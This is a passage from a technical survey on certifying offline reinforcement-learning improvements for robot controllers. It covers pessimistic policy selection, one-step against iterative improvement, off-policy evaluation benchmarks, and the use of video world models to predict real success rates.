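The selected policy π̂ can't be worse than the old policy π_b if the search includes π_b and Ξ contains the true model. The old policy's gain over itself is zero in every model, so G(π_b) = 0 and the search selects a policy with G(π̂) ≥ 0. Since G is the smallest gain in any model in Ξ, the real gain is at least G(π̂).

The guarantee holds however many wrong models the set contains alongside the true one. Wrong models can only lower G(π̂) towards zero, in which case the method may return the old policy. If Ξ contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, deploying π̂ only when G(π̂) is above zero is a certificate at level δ.

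ARMOR (2023) applies relative pessimism to learned models, and ATAC (2022) applies it to Q-functions. The Q-function version uses the performance difference lemma with the two policies swapped:

J(π) − J(π_b) = E[ Q^π(s, π) − Q^π(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with (s, a) from d^b.

This average is over the old policy's states and actions, which the log contains. The method replaces Q^π with the plausible function that makes the average smallest. The average is zero for the old policy whichever function is used, so the same argument works, apart from sampling error, as long as the plausible functions include the true Q^π.

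### When the argument fails

If the true model isn't in the set, the guarantee no longer holds, and the analyst gets no warning. For example, if every model in Ξ predicts that the gripper holds on at high speed, the worst-case gain of a fast controller might be +5 points even though its true gain over the old controller is −20 points. The true model can be missing for any of the reasons that cause evaluation bias, or because the analyst drew the set too narrowly.

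The old policy's absence from the search is easier to notice, because the best worst-case gain can then be negative. For example, engineers might train a small neural network to replace a long hand-written program that the network can't reproduce. The best worst-case gain could then be −3 points, so the new controller might score up to 3 points below the old program. The operator can see the negative number and keep the old program.

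The search should also include policies that choose at random. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible changes and two models. The first change gains 1 point in one model and nothing in the other, and the second does the reverse. Each change alone has a worst-case gain of zero, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an average gain of half a point in either model.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, and so is just finding the worst model for a given policy. An incomplete search over models can miss the worst one and overstate the gain, whereas an incomplete search over policies only gives up some improvement. Petrik and colleagues propose making the problem tractable by treating the transitions after the old policy's own actions as known exactly. Laroche and colleagues object that if the old policy has some chance of taking each action in every state, this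 approximation removes all the pessimism and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning.

### One round of improvement or several

Another way to stay within the evidence is to improve the policy only once. By the performance difference lemma, a new policy is at least as good as the old one if its average advantage A^b is zero or more in every state. This condition involves only the old policy's Q-function. Wherever the new policy matches the old one, its average advantage is zero, so only the values of the changed actions need to be accurate.

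*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* compares one round of policy improvement with two methods that repeat the improvement step. The first of these fully refits the Q-function to each new policy, and the second alternates small updates of the Q-function and the policy. The scores below are for simulated robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Robot and source of the data | One round | Several full rounds | Alternating small updates |
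|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert policies | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

In the repeated versions, each round can exploit and then amplify the previous round's errors. These versions did better on random data, which covers many more actions. The researchers tuned each method by running it in the simulator, so the scores don't show what an operator could achieve from a log alone.

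A single round of improvement can miss gains that need two changes at once. Suppose a grip from above leads to success 50% of the time. A grip from the side succeeds only 30% of the time because the old controller usually moves too fast after it. At low speed, it would succeed 90% of the time. The first round slows the move after a side grip but still chooses the grip from above, because the side grip's value under the old Q-function is only 0.3. Under the new policy's Q-function, that value is 0.9, so a second round would switch to the side grip.

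Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, instead study how far a policy should move in each step when a penalty keeps it near a reference. The standard method, TD3+BC, always uses the logged actions as the reference. They train a chain of policies, using each policy as the reference for the next, and deploy the last.

On nine simulated locomotion tasks, TD3+BC and a chain of four did about equally well when the total allowed movement was small, with average scores of 66.6 and 69.1. At medium settings, TD3+BC fell to 41.9 while the chain rose to 79.9. At the largest settings both did badly, scoring 19.3 and 41.4. The chain is therefore less sensitive to this setting, which is hard to choose offline.

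The new reference points may not be the reason, since the average score hardly changed when Choi and colleagues anchored all the later policies to the first one instead. With another training method, longer chains collapsed on some expert data where a single step worked well.

Their theoretical bound doesn't certify an improvement either. Under the bound, the average Q-value over the logged states rises by at least an amount that depends on how far the policies moved, minus the optimisation errors and twice the error of the learned Q-function. This average uses the old policy's states and a fixed Q-function, so it can rise while the real return falls.

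### The gains that are given up

All these methods reject some policies that are better. In the example with small and large parts, copying the old controller on large parts guarantees a placement rate of 75%, but a firm grip on every part might have reached 93%. The operator may lose as much as 18 points by copying the old controller, because they can't tell from the log whether the firm grip would do better.

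How much this matters depends on the quality of the old policy, which Laroche and colleagues varied in randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the old policy was poor and very random, almost any change helped, and ordinary reinforcement learning beat SPIBB on small datasets. When it was already close to optimal, only SPIBB remained safe in its worst 1% of runs.

SPIBB can recover some of the lost gains if the operator deploys its policy and keeps logging. In the earlier example, the new controller still moves fast 10% of the time. After another 1,000 moves, the log contains about 200 fast ones, enough for SPIBB to use their estimated value. The variant that removes unpromising rare actions might have dropped fast moves if the first few happened to turn out badly, and no more would then be logged.

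## How well have offline estimates predicted real performance?

The guarantees in the previous section depend on assumptions that researchers can't confirm from the log, so they also test estimators by estimating the returns of many policies from a log, then running those policies and comparing the results. On a standard benchmark of simulated robots, the best of ten estimators had an average error of more than a third of the gap between the worst and best policies. Models that generate video of real robots have ranked policies well, but the studies include too few real trials to confirm a gain of a few percentage points.

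### An early comparison without a winner

In 2019, Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight environments, from a small graph with four steps per episode to the Atari racing game Enduro with 1,000. In each environment, they treated the candidate policy's average return over 10,000 runs as its true return. They then counted how often each method came within 10% of the most accurate one.

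No method was consistently the best. MAGIC blends importance weighting with a fitted Q-function, and it came close to the best in 30% of cases when fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) supplied that function. FQE alone did so in 23.7% of cases, and the best method that used only importance weights did so in 4.7%. FQE was the best choice when data were scarce. Simulation in a learned model, which many researchers treated as the default, was not among the recommended methods.

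This score compares the methods only with one another. If every method is badly wrong, one of them still comes out on top.

### Three measures of accuracy

DOPE, a benchmark that Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2021, made it easier to compare results across papers. It supplies logs from simulated robots and a fixed set of policies to evaluate, and it scores an estimator in three main ways:

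- Rank correlation compares the estimated order of the policies with their true order. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- Regret is the return an operator would lose by deploying the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best policy in the set.
- Absolute error is the average distance between the estimated and true returns.

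Dividing regret and absolute error by the range between the worst and best policies makes them comparable across robots. The table gives averages over 15 logs from three simulated robots. These averages come from *ADM-v2*, the 2026 paper that introduced the model in the last row.

| Method | Rank correlation | Regret | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Doubly robust | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
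| Importance sampling | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Ensemble of one-step models | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ADM-v2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Someone who knew only the worst and best returns could guess the midpoint for every policy and be off by at most 0.5. The first four methods had average errors above 0.5.

An estimator can also do well on one measure and less well on another. The ensemble ordered the policies better than FQE did, but the policy it ranked first was slightly worse than FQE's. On one log from Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, ADM-v2 had a rank correlation of 0.89 and an absolute error of 0.58. An operator could have used those estimates to shortlist policies, but not to forecast any policy's return.

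### Full-length rollouts with fewer handovers

ADM-v2 reduces the compounding error of one-step models by feeding predicted states back into the model less often. It encodes a starting state once, then predicts each of the next few states directly from that state and the actions taken since. After a set number of steps, between two and six depending on the task, it starts again from a predicted state. With five steps, a 1,000-step episode needs about 200 restarts instead of 1,000. The policy still chooses every action from a predicted state, so prediction errors can affect its behaviour.

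The design generally made ADM-v2 more accurate than the older models. When recorded actions were replayed for 1,000 steps, the older models' errors often grew enormously, while ADM-v2's usually stayed lower. In two tasks where a policy was trained inside each model, only ADM-v2's estimates stayed close to the policy's real returns as it trained. This is a harder test than evaluating finished policies, because training tends to exploit a model's mistakes. Here, a penalty on uncertain predictions discouraged that.

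ADM-v2's accuracy still varied a lot between logs. On one Hopper log with data from many stages of training, its rank correlation was 0.97 and its error 0.08. On the log from an expert policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, its rank correlation was only 0.15. The policy it ranked first fell short of the best by 44% of the range, compared with 6% for FQE's choice. ADM-v2 did much better on the expert logs for the other two robots, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.87. Even an operator whose old controller already works well would therefore find it hard to predict how accurate ADM-v2 will be.

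The paper's error bound doesn't help certify an improvement because, even with a perfect model, it is larger than any improvement the candidate policy could offer. The same is true of the earlier bound based on KL divergence.

The comparison may also be unfair to FQE, whose accuracy depends heavily on its settings. The researchers ran the learned models themselves but took the results for FQE and the other model-free methods from the 2021 benchmark. FQE did better in the *RoboFQE* experiments on long tasks with camera images, where its error was about a tenth of the best video model's. An estimator's rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how it will do on another kind of task.

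### Running a robot policy inside a video model

Many recent robot policies take camera images and a written instruction as input. To simulate such a policy, a model has to generate the images that the cameras would record. The policy uses these images to choose its next movements, the model generates the images that would follow, and this repeats until the episode ends. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

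Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to evaluate robot policies. Given the current images from four cameras and a series of planned robot poses, their version generates all four views together. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Episodes lasted eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos.

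The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low. Underestimating is the safer error when an operator compares a candidate's predicted rate with the old controller's real rate, because it leads to rejecting good candidates more often than to approving bad ones. Running both controllers in the model removes any error they share, but can also shrink the gap between them. If a model halves every success rate, a real improvement from 80% to 90% appears as one from 40% to 45%.

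The researchers also edited the starting images to see what would make the strongest policy fail. The model predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a coloured cloth in the background would matter more, and an unfamiliar object to handle would matter most. Tests with real objects confirmed this order, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With unfamiliar objects, all five policies did badly, so it was hard to tell which was best.

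Other edits added hazards. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard. When the researchers staged both scenes with props, the real robot did the same. An imperfect model is useful here because a predicted failure gives the operator something specific to test, and a confirmed failure is a sound reason to reject a candidate. A prediction of no failures is much weaker evidence that a candidate is safe.

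### Imagined successes

Video models can predict that a robot will succeed when it would actually fail. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data. Most video models for robots learn from human demonstrations, which are nearly all successful. A model that has rarely seen a missed grasp may generate a video of the object in the gripper even when the policy misses by a centimetre.

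The researchers addressed this by having a robot collect data through play. One AI model proposed tasks based on the scene, and a second tried to carry them out, for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. The resulting 30 hours of data contained many slips, collisions and missed grasps. The researchers then built 18 policies of widely varying quality and ran each one 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the model trained on this data. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88. Models trained on six hours of human demonstrations or human play did worse, most often by predicting successes that did not happen on the real robot.

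The difference in data quantity doesn't explain everything. In a separate test on more than 500 recorded clips, the researchers compared a model trained on six hours of demonstrations with one trained on six hours of robot play. On successful episodes, the two models generated video about equally close to the real video. On missed grasps, the play model had an error of 0.066 on a standard measure of visual difference, compared with 0.080 for the demonstration model.

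If the old controller rarely fails, the arm operator's log has the same weakness as the demonstrations, and it gives a model little information about how the new controller might fail. PlayWorld solves this by collecting new data on the robot, which goes beyond evaluation from a fixed log.

Wrongly predicted successes do even more damage when a policy trains inside the model. Yin and colleagues trained policies this way and raised real success rates by up to 65%. But when the model was trained on demonstrations, the policy learned to exploit failures that the model showed as successes, and its real success rate could fall.

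Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, found the same bias in other teams' models. They organised a public challenge, collected 324,000 short video segments from more than 100 entrants, and joined the segments into complete episodes. On four tasks, including folding boxes and pouring fries, the challenge models often overestimated a policy's success rate on the real robot. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates.

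### Convincing video, wrong outcome

A model can generate realistic video and still be a poor evaluator. Ma and colleagues compared automatic measures of video quality with human judgements of whether each generated episode was realistic and ended in the right outcome. The correlation with those judgements was 0.88 for a measure of whether objects keep their appearance and −0.45 for a measure of whether the background stays stable. A frozen image would have a perfectly stable background without showing any effect of the policy's actions.

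Short clips can also be misleading. Several models that started well lost the camera angle or let objects change identity over 40 seconds. Keeping the first image and a summary of earlier motion in memory reduced this drift. GigaWorld-1 uses such a memory. Its main reported improvement, 14.9% over the strongest general-purpose video generator, is an average of six video measures and doesn't measure agreement with real success rates.

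The judge is another source of error. People rated the challenge episodes on a four-level scale, where the top two levels mean the model predicted the right outcome and the bottom two mean it didn't. Ma and colleagues trained an automatic judge that gave the same rating as people for 87.8% of videos and was within one level for 99.2%. But if the judge confuses the middle two levels, it can count a wrong prediction as right. If it makes such mistakes more often for one policy than for another, generating more videos won't remove the bias.

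### Recorded actions and simulated references

Some tests replay the actions from a real episode inside the model, rather than letting the policy choose them, and check how closely the generated video matches the recording. PlayWorld's test on 500 clips worked this way. Replay is useful for finding which physical events a model gets wrong, but it is an easier test than evaluating a policy. If the generated arm stops a centimetre short of a part, the gripper in a replay still closes on schedule because it follows the recorded commands. A policy acting inside the model would respond to the gap, which could change the rest of the episode.

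*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches. Its model, trained on 30,110 hours of data from 22 kinds of robot, had the best overall score on a replay benchmark of 21 episodes, 6.09 out of 8. The model had been fine-tuned on data from the same source as the benchmark, so this score doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

Policies' success rates in PrimeSim, a video model, had a correlation of 0.99 with their rates in LIBERO, a physics simulator. PlayWorld's correlation of 0.88 isn't comparable, because its reference was a real robot. A simulator can repeat a test thousands of times under identical conditions, which removes most of the noise from the reference. However, agreement with a simulator shows only that the video model reproduces the simulator's physics, including its simplifications of friction and contact. The same limitation applies to DOPE,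 whose true returns also come from simulators.

In a further set of tests, PrimeSim scored 85.7 for keeping objects unchanged when the robot passed without touching them, but only 37.1 for reproducing pushes, pulls, rotations and drops. Both were the best scores among six models. It scored 70.2 for reproducing the effect of small changes in an action, while the best model scored 77.0. Reproducing these effects matters most for certification because a new controller often differs from the old one only in small adjustments.

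### Why a high correlation doesn't certify a small gain

Correlation measures how well a model distinguishes policies across the whole range of quality, but an operator needs to distinguish two good ones. If a model evaluates six weaker controllers along with the new and old ones, the correlation can be high even when the model ranks the new and old controllers in the wrong order.

| Success rate | A | B | C | D | E | F | New | Old |
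|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Predicted | 5% | 24% | 25% | 45% | 46% | 65% | 77% | 70% |

The correlation between predicted and real performance is 0.98, and no prediction is off by more than 7 points. But the model predicts that the new controller is 7 points better than the old one, when it is really 5 points worse. The correlation is high because the weaker controllers are easy to tell apart.

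Choromanski and colleagues also report mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy the model misorders it with, then averages these gaps across all policies. In the table, the new and old controllers each contribute 0.05 and the other six contribute nothing, so the result is 0.0125, where 0 is perfect. The measure gives little weight to misordering similar policies, which is reasonable for making a shortlist but not for certification, which depends on ordering the new and old controllers correctly.

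The margin rule gives the right threshold. If each predicted rate can be off by up to 7 points and the predicted gain is 5 points, the real change could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 19. If the log gives the old controller's real rate almost exactly, the range narrows to between a loss of 2 and a gain of 12, so a loss is still possible.

A smaller predicted gain can be enough when the model makes similar errors on both controllers. If it underrates both by between 8 and 12 points, the predicted gain is off by at most 4, so a predicted gain of 5 means a real gain of at least 1. Similar controllers probably share much of their error, but an operator needs evidence for this, such as the errors in predicted differences between similar policies, and a correlation across 18 very different policies doesn't provide it.

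The number of real trials also limits what we can learn from these studies. With 20 trials, as in PlayWorld, a policy that succeeds half the time has a measured success rate with a standard error of 11 points. If the policies' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each policy had 20 real and 50 simulated runs, even a perfect model would have an expected correlation of only about 0.93. PlayWorld's correlation of 0.88 may therefore understate the model's accuracy. The experiment also couldn't confirm that the model was accurate to within 3 points, because measuring a single policy's success rate that precisely, with 95% confidence, can take more than 1,000 real trials.

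A company that has already deployed many upgrades could set its margin by comparing the gain the model predicted for each one with the gain measured after deployment. If the next upgrade is of the same kind as 19 earlier ones, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the model overstates its gain by more than it did for any of them. The largest of those 19 overstatements is therefore a reasonable margin at the 5% level.

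Setting this margin also requires many real trials. With 20 per controller, a measured gain has a standard error of about 16 points, so the largest overstatement would mostly be due to chance. With 2,000 per controller, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. The margin also stops being valid if engineers train new controllers inside the model, because those controllers can exploit model errors that the earlier ones never encountered.
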